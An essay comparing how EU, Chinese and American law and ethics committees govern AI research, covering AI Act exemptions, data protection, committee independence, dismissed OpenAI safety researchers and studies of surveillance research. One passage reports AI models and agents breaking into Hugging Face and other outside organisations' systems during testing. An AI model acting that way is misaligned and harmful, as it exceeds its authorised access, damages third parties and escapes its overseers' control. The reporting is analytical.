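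Both sides therefore rely on the same non-binding text. They agree that some internal use is covered, but disagree about whether coverage is the exception or the rule. On Pistillo's reading, Article 2(6) still exempts small experimental models that scientists build to study how AI fails, but would be hard to apply to a system intended to speed up development of a company's next commercial model.

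The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the model-sharing site. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). A company can hardly call its use of a model purely internal after the model has broken into somebody else's computers, but it could still argue that it was only testing the model before release. If the Act applies, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks.

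### Missing guidance and a limited amendment

The Commission has acknowledged the uncertainty. On its website Interoperable Europe, it announced guidance on the AI Act for 2026 and noted requests for more detail on the research exemptions. European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a fuller text, which names Articles 2(6) and 2(8) and mentions pre-clinical research and product development. The Commission did not appear to have published the guidance by early December 2026. The guidance's focus on medical research suggests that it may not help a computer scientist who wants to upload a language model.

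The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It left both exclusions unchanged. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, it delayed the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and education from August 2026 to December 2027. A university that publishes a hiring program before then faces less legal risk, even on the broad reading of "commercial activity". The amendment also extended the rules on real-world testing to more kinds of products, a change that Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* dates to 2 August 2026.

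The amendment also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. A recital states that the bans should not prevent developers from building the technical ability to generate images. However, Wernick and Meding find very little room in the Act for research on banned systems. Article 2(6) protects only systems made for science, so a laboratory that examines a banned commercial product could count as an illegal user of it.

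### Personal data for training

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to public data as well as private data, so a laboratory that downloads posts needs a legal basis even if the writers posted them publicly under their own names. A public university can usually rely on its task in the public interest, and a company on its legitimate interests if people's rights don't outweigh them.

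Researchers can then reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it longer than usual. If writing to everyone in a dataset would take disproportionate effort, they can publish a notice instead. They can also refuse to delete a person's data if deletion would seriously damage the research. In return, they must collect no more data than they need and, where possible, replace names with codes or remove identifying details entirely.

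EU rules give extra protection to data about political opinions, health, religion and some other matters. A team generally needs a person's explicit consent to use such data, unless that person has clearly chosen to make it public or a law allows its use for research. Since those laws are often national, a dataset can be easier to use in one member state than in another.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data may not be anonymous if somebody could extract that data from it. A laboratory that publishes its model may therefore be publishing information about the people in its training data.

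The AI Act also contains a data rule that could help researchers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows developers and users of all kinds of AI to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems could do so. Anyone using this permission must show that artificial or anonymous data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. It is unclear whether a purely scientific laboratory can use the permission, because Article 2(6) excludes its systems from the Act.

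### Ethics committees in the member states

EU law requires ethics review for clinical trials of medicines and medical devices, including devices that use AI. Most other AI research falls under national rules, which vary widely.

Sweden has one of the stricter laws on ethics review. Research that uses sensitive personal data or tries to influence people physically or psychologically needs approval from a state agency, the Swedish Ethical Review Authority. Deliberately starting such work without approval is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Germany has no general law requiring ethics review of research outside medicine. Many universities have committees for it, but a German computer scientist might approach one only because a funder or journal asks for approval.

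### The ethics appraisal of EU grants

The Commission's ethics appraisal is the closest thing to a common European ethics review, but it covers only projects that apply for EU research funding. It is separate from the limits on Chinese participation in EU programmes, which are security controls.

The ethics review for Horizon Europe begins with a self-assessment, in which applicants fill in a table of ethics issues that has its own section on AI. In its instructions, the Commission asks whether a system could discriminate against people, influence their decisions or harm society, and mentions covert and deceptive AI as a possible concern. Applicants must consider the project's likely impact as well as its methods.

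Ethics experts then screen proposals that have done well enough in the scientific evaluation to be in line for funding. They can clear a project, clear it with conditions or send it for a full ethics assessment if the issues are serious or complex. A panel of experts carries out the assessment and can ask for more information. The Commission has to reject a project it finds ethically unacceptable, even if the science is good.

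Any conditions become part of the grant agreement. The Commission may require a team to submit its ethics committee's approval before recruiting volunteers, appoint an independent ethics adviser, or report on how it will prevent misuse of its results. Experts can check on the project later. If the team breaks the conditions, the Commission can demand changes, reduce the grant or end it.

The appraisal depends heavily on the self-assessment, because screeners have little evidence of a problem if the applicants don't recognise it and the proposal doesn't reveal it. Published figures on how many AI projects the experts flag are hard to find. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether the appraisal changes much AI research or mostly adds a few reports to each project.

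### The chatbot laboratory in Sweden

Suppose the laboratory with the persuasive chatbot is at a Swedish university and has applied for a Horizon Europe grant. The AI Act probably doesn't apply, because the laboratory builds and uses the chatbot only for science. This is less certain if the team starts from a company's general-purpose model. Pistillo treats it as an open question whether a system made for research is exempt when the model inside it was made for other purposes, though the Act's wording may allow it.

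The position changes if a campaign consultancy joins the project and wants to use the chatbot. The Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so a trial on real voters could need an approved test plan. Participants would have to know the test's purpose, which is also an obstacle in China. The team would probably also struggle to meet the condition that the system's output be reversible, because nobody can reliably restore a voter's earlier opinion. If the chatbot used manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm, the Act would ban it.

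Data-protection law applies with or without the consultancy. Both the public posts in the training data and the volunteers' answers reveal political opinions. The volunteers can give explicit consent, but the laboratory can't realistically ask everyone whose posts it downloads. For those posts, it could rely on the national rules for research or argue that the writers clearly made their views public, which is more convincing for a politician's open account than for a comment in a neighbourhood group. It would also have to assess the privacy risks before starting, publish a notice and, before releasing the chatbot, test whether it repeats people's posts.

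The Swedish Ethical Review Authority would have to approve the project because it uses political opinions and tries to influence people. Using political opinions is enough by itself to require approval, so the laboratory would need it even if it only trained the chatbot without recruiting volunteers. An American laboratory could do the same work without review. In Germany, the law might not require ethics review for either version.

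The laboratory would declare to the Commission that its project involves human participants, personal data and AI. The screeners might well ask for a full assessment because the subject is political. They would probably want to see the Swedish approval, a plan for explaining the experiment to volunteers afterwards, and precautions against misuse by a political party or government.

The Swedish authority mainly weighs a study's scientific value against the risks to its participants. If the laboratory used Swedish rather than EU funding, the Commission would not appraise the work, and possibly nobody outside the team would have to consider how a propagandist could use the results.

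## Can an ethics committee refuse research that the state wants?

On paper, Chinese ethics committees, American institutional review boards (IRBs), the Swedish Ethical Review Authority and the European Commission can all refuse a project. But committee members may hesitate to use this power if the people who want the project also control their budget or their jobs.

Suppose a government department likes the laboratory's persuasive chatbot and offers to pay for a larger version, to use in public information campaigns. Whether a committee could realistically refuse depends on four things, which can serve as tests of independence:

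- who appoints and pays the committee;
- who can overrule it;
- whether anybody outside can see its decisions;
- whether outsiders can complain or sue.

### China: independent of whom?

Article 4 of the 2023 Measures provides that committees will work independently, but also that the institution whose projects they review will fund them from its budget. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. The Measures don't specify who chooses them or on what grounds they can be removed. At a public university, the president works under the leadership of a Communist Party committee, so the chain of command leads back to the state.

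Chinese scholars have openly criticised this arrangement. In *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China*, Chen and Zhang (2025), legal scholars in Changsha, argue that it is difficult to guarantee the independence of a hospital's internal committee because its daily work depends on the hospital. They want regional ethics review centres that don't rely on money from the institutions they review, and report that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Sichuan and Shandong have explored the idea. They write about biomedical research, but a university's AI committee depends on the university in much the same way.

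A regional centre would help a committee stand up to a hospital director or a star professor, but it might not help against a ministry. Chen and Zhang describe the government as a guardian of the public interest and worry mainly about research institutions' conflicts of interest. The service centres in the 2026 AI Measures follow a similar logic, because provincial governments and ministries set up and supervise them. If a ministry wanted the chatbot, a university committee with some outside members could be more independent of the ministry than the service centre.

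The state's formal power to overrule a committee is limited, since the experts who re-examine high-risk projects see only those that a committee has already approved. However, Article 29 tells those experts to consider "the requirements of technology development" as well as conditions in China. The university's committee knows what the experts will look for, so the clause could make its own review more lenient too. (Chinese conditions could also count against a project, for example if no laboratory in the country could yet control the system safely.)

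A ministry could also get around a committee by changing the rules the committee applies. Under Article 54 of the 2023 Measures and Article 35 of the 2026 AI Measures, a ministry's special rules for its own field prevail if they conform to the "spirit" of the general rules. Neither article specifies who judges whether they conform. A ministry could write lighter rules for a field it wants to promote, although this would be an impractical way to get a single project approved.

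### Secrets, soldiers and the Party

Article 3 of the 2023 Measures has a separate rule for work involving national security, state secrets, trade secrets and "sensitive issues", which must be done "properly and in accordance with laws and regulations" (CSET's translation). Chinese law defines state secrets, at least in broad terms, but the measures don't define sensitive issues. A study of how a chatbot changes political opinions could easily count as sensitive.

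This clause probably limits what a committee may publish rather than exempting projects from ethics review, because it comes at the end of a paragraph on openness and supervision. Article 8 also forbids members to disclose state secrets they learn of during a review, which suggests that committees do review secret projects. But an official could argue from the wording that a sensitive project needs a separate procedure, and the text would give a committee little basis for objecting.

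It is even less clear how the rules apply to military research. The science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, helped issue the 2023 Measures, so they were presumably meant to cover military research in some form. But the Measures assign supervision to provincial departments and to ministries under the State Council, and the commission is neither. They don't specify who would organise a re-examination for an army laboratory.

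The AI measures contain no explicit political test, so how far a committee must protect the Party is a matter of interpretation. Article 2 of the draft refers to "public order", which CSET's summary describes as "Communist Party-led social order". The final measures don't mention the Party.

Still, the summary is a reasonable guess at how officials might apply the rule. Both sets of measures require compliance with China's constitution, which since 2018 has described Party leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism. A committee probably couldn't openly refuse the government's chatbot on the grounds that it would strengthen the Party's hold on public opinion. It could more safely object that the volunteers hadn't given proper consent or that the data was insecure. If the ministry fixed those problems, the committee would have no acceptable reason left to refuse.

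The industry ministry both leads the supervision of AI ethics and promotes the AI industry. In its explanation of the 2026 AI Measures, the ministry presents ethics governance as necessary for both safety and the "high-quality development" of industry. These aims are often compatible, since scandals hurt business, but when they conflict, the ministry has to choose between them.

Outsiders can see little of this, because committees must publish their rules and procedures but not their decisions. Chen and Zhang propose a searchable online register of review outcomes, so that committees treat similar cases alike, and a public platform that would include rejected gene-enhancement projects. They model the register on China Judgments Online, the national database of court decisions. The model is slightly awkward because Chinese courts have published far fewer judgments there since 2020.

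Anyone may report a violation of research ethics to the institution doing the research or to the department that supervises it. Neither set of measures guarantees the complainant an answer or a right to sue. A committee under pressure has somewhat better protection, because a higher authority investigates if the head of an institution is suspected of obstructing a review. That could restrain a university president, but it helps less if the pressure comes from the higher authority itself.

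### American boards and the institutions that pay them

American universities also appoint and pay the boards that review their research. At least one member must have no other tie to the institution, and members can't vote on a project in which they have a conflict of interest. Most boards are at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

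An American IRB's refusal has firmer legal protection than a Chinese committee's. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, university officials may stop research that a board has approved, but "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". The Chinese measures provide no way to overturn a refusal, but they don't explicitly forbid it.

The federal government can bypass a board in some cases, though. The head of an agency decides whether the Common Rule covers a particular activity, and can waive the rule for specific research if the alternative procedures respect the principles of the Belmont Report. An agency that wanted the chatbot could therefore try to remove the project from the board's review. Universities also depend on federal grants, which gives the government leverage over them, but there is no good evidence that it has used this leverage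 to change an IRB's decision.

An alternative is to hire a board from outside the university. GAO found that independent IRBs reviewed 25 percent of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, while mergers, partly driven by private equity, reduced the number of these boards. They don't answer to the university, but they need customers. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* notes that some experts see them as beholden to clients or shareholders. A Penn Medicine news release describes a proposal by the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch and Stephen Rosenfeld, then chair of SACHRP, for non-profit boards independent of research institutions. The proposed boards resemble Chen and Zhang's regional centres, except that the state wouldn't run them.

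IRBs must keep minutes that record votes and the reasons for refusing a project or requiring changes to it. Federal inspectors can read them, but the public normally can't, unless a state university has to release them under a public records law. Inspections are rare. GAO counted about 2,300 boards in the United States and found that the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) averaged 133. Neither agency had measured whether IRBs protect people, and in December 2025 OHRP said that staff cuts were slowing its efforts to improve oversight.

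With so few inspections, federal officials are unlikely to interfere routinely in boards' decisions, but a board that always gives way to its university might also go unnoticed for years.

The Common Rule gives research subjects no right to sue, but they can sometimes sue under state law. Members of the Havasupai tribe sued over the use of their blood samples, and in 2010 Arizona State University agreed to pay them $700,000 and return the samples. Such a lawsuit comes after the harm, and voters misled by a government chatbot would find it much harder to show that a university owed them anything.

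### Classified research on people

Military sponsors must follow additional rules when they study human subjects. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research* describes the rules for classified projects. The full institutional review board (IRB) must review every classified project, and at least one voting member must not be a federal employee. The consent procedure must tell volunteers that the research is classified and explain what that means for them. The board must also decide whether volunteers need to see classified material to make an informed choice.

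A board member who disagrees with the decision may appeal to the Secretary of Defense. Few ethics systems let a single dissenter appeal to someone so senior, but the secretary also heads the department that wants the research. According to Michigan State University, the part of the department that conducts or supports a classified study must also carry out an administrative review of it, so this extra check comes from the sponsor too.

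The American rules for secret research are much more specific than Article 3 of China's 2023 Measures. They require the review committee to include at least one person from outside the federal government, although that person can't tell the public what the committee discussed. The military has also begun to adapt the rules to AI, and the U.S. Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) includes a new section on it. But the rules cover only research on human subjects, so they may not apply to a weapons laboratory that trains a model on satellite images.

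### Dissent inside a private laboratory

Companies that pay for their own research often have no IRB to refuse a project, so objections have to come from employees. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows how vulnerable such employees can be, though the company and the researchers disagree about almost everything else in the case.

The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

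OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct and that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company has not published its evidence. Constantin writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

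The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests. They warned in a joint letter on 8 October that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

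Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since a company has to protect the details of its systems, and disappearing messages make an investigation harder. But it needed no outside approval to remove people who were helping an outside body examine it.

The law would probably not have protected them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, who says California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. Bullock thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection. California's AI law of 2025 added protections for some AI workers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion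 of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

Raising concerns internally is safer, but it may not stop anything. Twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to OpenAI on 29 October about the dismissals. Citing The New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Unlike an IRB, which could have delayed the tests, the employees could only advise their managers.

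In this case, parts of the government favored more disclosure. California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and the members of Congress asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers. A laboratory can therefore be fairly independent of the state and still leave its own researchers unable to refuse a project.

### The Commission as funder and reviewer

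For EU grants, the Commission drafts the research topics, chooses the winning proposals and runs the ethics appraisal. It selects and pays outside ethics experts but makes the final decision itself. If the government department with the chatbot were part of the Commission, the same institution would want the research, pay for it and judge its ethics.

This double role gives the Commission unusually strong power over research teams, because it can withhold money until a team fixes a problem. It also gives the Commission a reason not to examine proposals too closely. Rejecting a proposal at that stage wastes months of work on something that has already won a scientific competition, and it may embarrass the officials who wrote the topic. Requiring an ethics adviser and a few reports is much easier. The European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, has a similar arrangement in which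 ethics experts advise and the Commission decides.

Outsiders have more legal options against the Commission than against most universities. A rejected applicant can ask for an internal review or go to the EU's General Court. Any EU resident can complain to the European Ombudsman or request documents, but a member of the public rarely has the right to challenge a grant.

One such request concerned iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested an automated lie detector for travellers at borders. Patrick Breyer, a German politician and later a member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's documents, including ethics reports, and sued when the EU's research agency withheld many of them. In 2021 the General Court annulled part of the refusal but accepted that commercial interests justified keeping much of the material secret. The Court of Justice rejected his appeal in 2023, four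 years after the project ended.

National committees can be better protected from political pressure, even when they belong to the state. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority is a government agency, but a current or former judge chairs each of its review panels, and researchers can appeal to a separate board. Sweden's constitution forbids ministers from telling an agency how to apply the law in an individual case. The authority's decisions are generally public records. A Swedish minister who wanted the chatbot would have to wait for the authority's decision or persuade parliament to change the law.

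### Why refusals are hard to find

The best evidence of an ethics committee's independence would be a case in which it refused a project the state clearly wanted and continued to operate afterward. Well-documented cases of this kind involving AI are hard to find in China, the EU or the United States.

This is partly because there are few public records of refusals. Chinese institutions must register approved high-risk projects on the national platform, but not refused ones. American boards send their reasons for refusing a project to the researcher and the university. GAO found that even the official data on how many projects each board reviews were unreliable. The Commission tells applicants why it rejected them, but they have little reason to publish the letter.

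Committees also rarely need to refuse a project. They can ask for changes, as Stanford's ethics panel did, until the project is acceptable or the team gives up. Researchers who expect objections may never apply. We therefore can't tell from a lack of refusals whether a committee is doing its job well or approving everything its employer sends it.

The absence of known refusals can't prove that Chinese committees always obey the state or that Western ones would resist it. Anyone who claims a system is independent therefore has to rely mostly on its rules. Completed projects are also ambiguous evidence. For example, nobody stopped Chinese research on recognising Uyghur faces, but that doesn't show whether an ethics committee ever saw it.

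It would be more useful to compare how often committees demand serious changes to projects from state programmes and to projects that researchers proposed themselves. If the risks were similar but committees demanded such changes much less often for the state's projects, that would be a sign of pressure. The Commission has the records to compare its own grants this way, and Chinese universities could do the same with their committees' files.

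## Have ethics rules kept researchers out of surveillance work?

Refusals are rarely recorded, so the best evidence of how ethics rules affect research is published work. Surveillance is a good field to examine because governments want it, many people think it harmful, and much of it begins in university papers that anybody can read. If ethics rules hold researchers back, there should be less surveillance research where the rules are strict, and few papers that use data from people who never properly agreed to take part.

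### Three hundred students in Dalian

In *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to identify which parts of a face reveal a person's ethnic group. They collected photographs of Uyghurs, Tibetans and Koreans in China. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority whom the authorities in the western region of Xinjiang watch closely. China denies mistreating them.

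IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, an article in a video surveillance trade publication, describes the experiment. The team photographed 300 students aged 18 to 22 at Dalian Minzu University, which teaches ethnic minorities, with 100 from each of three ethnic groups. It then compared how well different areas of the face predicted ethnicity. An area covering the eyes, nose and mouth was the most accurate, at 78 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. The same areas were unsuitable for recognising individuals, so the method was useful only for sorting people by ethnicity.

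The researchers suggested their work might help anthropologists, but also wrote that face recognition had "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security", as Needham reported for Reuters in September 2021. The Chinese government funded the study. Chinese police were already using software that alerts them when a camera films somebody who looks Uyghur, and IPVM links Huawei, Megvii, Dahua and Hikvision to such products. IPVM doesn't show that any of these companies used the Dalian method, which would probably do much worse on a busy street than on students posing in good light.

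The study came under outside scrutiny partly because one of its authors, Wanquan Liu, worked at Curtin University in Australia. A graduate student, Os Keyes, drew attention to it on Twitter in May 2019. Yves Moreau, a professor of engineering at the University of Leuven in Belgium, began pressing the publisher, Wiley, to retract the study. Wiley at first defended it as "about a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and argued that face recognition benefits from research on people who aren't white. American review boards have to make much the same separation between research and its uses when they disregard long-range effects.

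Curtin investigated the narrower question of whether Liu had followed the rules, and concluded in August 2021 that he had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethics approval. The research team had sent Wiley a consent form and an approval letter from Dalian Minzu University. The form was undated and unsigned, and described the research as non-commercial but did not mention that students would be sorted by ethnicity. The letter was dated two months after the team had submitted the paper. Curtin told Reuters that Liu had done the work informally and without its knowledge. Liu refused to answer some of the allegations, resigned and took a post at Sun Yat-sen University in China.

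Curtin asked Wiley to retract the paper. Wiley had attached an expression of concern to it in September 2020 and promised to look at the case again. In 2024 the journal published a correction to the expression of concern, which suggests that it had not retracted the paper by then. The engineering association IEEE retracted another study based on the same photographs, saying that the database no longer existed and that the researchers had not answered questions about consent.

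An Australian ethics system condemned the Dalian study three years after it was published. China's 2023 Measures would now require ethics review of a similar experiment, but the university that wrote the late approval letter would probably carry out the review.

### Retractions over consent

Moreau had more success with research on DNA. One study in the journal *Human Genetics* looked for gene variants that affect face shape in 612 Uyghurs from Tumxuk, a city in Xinjiang. In an ethics statement quoted by For Better Science (2021), a journalist's blog, the researchers said that all participants had given written consent and that the ethics committee of the Institute of Forensic Science of China had approved the work. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal* identifies one of the authors as Li Caixia, chief forensic scientist at the Ministry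 of Public Security, which runs the police. The editors retracted the paper in August 2021.

That December, *Human Genetics* retracted another paper on genetic differences among Chinese ethnic groups because of doubts about consent. Three of its authors, including both lead authors, agreed to withdraw it, according to The Intercept (2021).

The largest batch came in February 2024, when *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers. The Taipei Times (2024) describes one that used blood from 120 Tibetans in Lhasa. Its authors, too, had reported written consent from everyone and approval from Fudan University's ethics committee. But written consent means little if people can't safely refuse, and several researchers behind the retracted papers had links to the Chinese police, which Moreau said "voids any notion of free informed consent".

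Later cases show how hard it can be to check a claim of ethics approval. *Frontiers in Genetics* retracted a study of DNA from Xinjiang because the ethics committee it named could not confirm that it had reviewed the work. *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper by Zhan, Adnan and colleagues after they told the editors that a police officer may have been in the team that collected blood (*Retraction Note*, 2024). Two authors disagreed with the retraction.

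Institutions outside China have had similar problems. One paper on Uyghur DNA stated that Danish law did not require ethics approval for the work. Its publisher consulted the co-authors' institution and the local ethics committee but could not establish whether that was true, and retracted the paper in November 2025. In the United States, two researchers published a study that claimed to detect "criminal tendency" from photographs of faces. They retracted it because they had not asked their ethics committee for approval.

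In nearly all these cases, the stated reason for the retraction was a problem with consent or approval, not how the results could be used. A team that explained everything to willing volunteers could still produce an effective tool for ethnic profiling, and these rules would give a journal no reason to reject the paper. Publishers have tightened their procedures somewhat. Springer Nature told Times Higher Education that it had asked editors to take extra care where people may not have consented freely, and Elsevier told the magazine that it had begun drafting guidelines for research on face recognition.

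The retractions don't show how common such failures are, or whether they are more common in China. Moreau and other critics looked for papers on Chinese minorities. An equally thorough search for American or European papers with doubtful consent might also find many.

### What researchers thought in 2020

In 2020, the journal *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers who worked on facial recognition, computer vision and AI. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* summarises the answers. About a quarter accepted biometric research on vulnerable groups if the people consented, while 71 percent thought such research was or might be unethical. More than 40 percent wanted a ban on real-time mass surveillance using facial recognition.

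The researchers were less strict about their own data. Only 193 of the 480 thought a team needed specific informed consent from the people whose faces it used. Nearly 20 percent thought researchers should be free to use any photograph they found online, according to ID Tech Wire. Just under half wanted facial-recognition research to require approval from an ethics committee, but far fewer trusted the committees to review it well.

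Two-thirds of the respondents were from Europe and North America, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion in China. People who answer surveys about ethics may also care more about the subject than people who don't. Researchers can disapprove of mass surveillance and still publish work that makes it easier.

### Counting papers and patents

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), a preprint whose final version appeared in *Nature* in 2025, is the broadest study of that problem. It covers computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. The team took papers from the field's leading conference, CVPR, from 1990 to 2020 and looked for patents that cited them, which yielded more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. They checked the links between papers and patents manually and found over 99 percent correct, though their method missed about a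 fifth of the real links.

The team then classed a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word indicating surveillance. Of the papers from the 1990s that any patent had cited, half were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For papers from the 2010s, the figure was 79 percent. The number of papers that surveillance patents cited rose more than fivefold between the two decades, but much of that increase came from patents overall citing three times as many computer vision papers.

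A keyword search can't show that anyone built a surveillance system. Patent lawyers tend to list every use they can think of, so a patent for a parking camera might count as surveillance because it mentions security in passing. The percentages also exclude papers that no patent cited.

Six people read 100 papers and 100 patents from 2010 to 2020 line by line. According to *Nature*'s press release on the final version, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about humans. In the preprint, 68 percent of the documents dealt specifically with bodies or body parts, most often faces. The 90 percent also includes work on places where people live and work, such as homes, offices and roads, so it counts some programs that few people would call surveillance, such as one that recognises office furniture.

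The readers also noticed that researchers often wrote about people as "objects". One paper on classifying objects never mentioned humans in its text, but its first figure included the categories "person" and "person sitting" in tiny print. This could weaken ethics review, because both the Commission's appraisal and China's 2023 Measures rely on researchers to recognise that their project raises ethical questions. A computer scientist who thinks of pedestrians as moving objects may not see any.

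The United States and China produced by far the most papers that surveillance patents later cited, and the United States produced more than the next several countries combined. But surveillance patents also cited work from other countries. Kalluri and colleagues looked at every country with at least ten papers that patents had cited. For 83 percent of those countries, surveillance patents had cited most of these papers.

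### Why another count is so much lower

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, a study for CSET, counted only research directly aimed at observing people. They chose six tasks:

- recognising faces;
- recognising the same person on different cameras, known as re-identification;
- recognising actions, such as running;
- recognising emotions;
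- counting crowds;
- detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system.

A language model searched the titles and abstracts of about 260,000 English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 and found these tasks in roughly 14,000, or 5.5 percent. In 2019 the share was 4 percent in both the United States and the EU and 6 percent in China. India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East had the highest shares, between 7 and 8 percent.

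The figures of 5.5 and 79 percent are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Acharya and colleagues classified each paper by the problem it addressed and calculated the share among all computer vision papers. Kalluri and colleagues classified each paper by what later patents citing it mentioned, and calculated the share only among papers that patents had cited. Acharya and colleagues would not count a paper on a better way to detect objects in general, but it would be part of the 79 percent if a patent citing it mentioned surveillance. About half of all computer vision papers in 2019 addressed general problems like this.

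CSET's narrow definition is a better guide than the patents to what researchers set out to do, although even face recognition has harmless uses, such as sorting holiday photographs. The patents are more useful for judging how general research may eventually be used. Adding broad terms such as "video surveillance" to CSET's search would still have left its total just under 7 percent, so the choice of search terms explains little of the gap.

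The studies also differ on which country leads. By CSET's count, Chinese institutions contributed to 6,293 surveillance papers over the five years and American ones to 1,894. China came first mainly because it published so much computer vision research of every kind. It was more specialised in certain tasks, and by 2019 it produced almost two-thirds of the research on re-identification. CSET counted papers of any quality, while Kalluri and colleagues counted only papers at a selective conference that usually meets in the United States.

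### Who sponsors the conferences

Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, examined 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored three major computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They checked each sponsor's website for military or surveillance products, then searched the web and six databases of companies involved in such work. They found that 44 percent of the sponsors had ties to such work, 29 percent to the military and another 15 percent to surveillance. About three in ten of these sponsors did not advertise the connection.

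| Study | What it measured | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | Share of computer vision papers on six surveillance tasks, 2019 | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Kalluri and colleagues | Number of conference papers that surveillance patents cite, 1990–2020 | Highest | Counted by country | Second highest |
| Garcia and Katirai | Share of conference sponsors with military or surveillance ties, 2004–2024 | 51% | Counted by country | 41% |

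Among American sponsors, 38 percent were military and 13 percent had surveillance ties, compared with 9 percent and 31 percent of Chinese sponsors. But Garcia and Katirai counted companies that did both military and surveillance work only as military, which lowers the surveillance figure for a country with many defence contractors. They also relied heavily on English sources, so they may have missed military contracts that Chinese companies announced only in Chinese.

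A sponsor's other business doesn't show what the researchers at a conference are working on. A large company may sell one product to an army and send a different team to the conference. The study's best evidence of a closer connection is one workshop, held at one of the conferences in 2020, which ran a competition to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour. AnyVision, an Israeli company whose face-recognition systems the authorities use to watch Palestinians, paid for the prizes and helped label the images.

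The competition's organisers wanted fairer face recognition, with good reason, because its errors can get innocent people arrested. But greater accuracy on darker faces also helps a police force that mostly watches people with darker faces. Wiley overlooked this when it praised the Dalian study for moving beyond white subjects.

### What the numbers can't separate

In the CSET figures, surveillance research has a 4 percent share in the United States and the EU and a 6 percent share in China, which then had no general requirement for ethics review of AI. The gap is real, but ethics rules are only one possible cause. Chinese police contracts reward companies for work on face recognition, which could raise China's share by two points even if every country had the same rules. Ethics review is also unlikely to explain the low American share, since IRBs generally exempt research on public photographs.

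Neither study can show whether the new Chinese rules have changed anything, because CSET's data end in 2019 and the patent study's papers end in 2020, while the 2023 Measures took effect in December 2023. Researchers could repeat CSET's count for the years before and after that date, and compare China with countries whose rules stayed the same. If the count fell only in China, that would be decent evidence that the rules had an effect, but not proof, because Chinese companies might have kept doing the work and stopped publishing it.

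### Joint papers with security-linked laboratories

Of the 1,894 American papers in CSET's count, 525 (28 percent) had a co-author at a Chinese institution. Such a study could fall under both countries' ethics rules, or the partners could collect the data wherever review is less strict.

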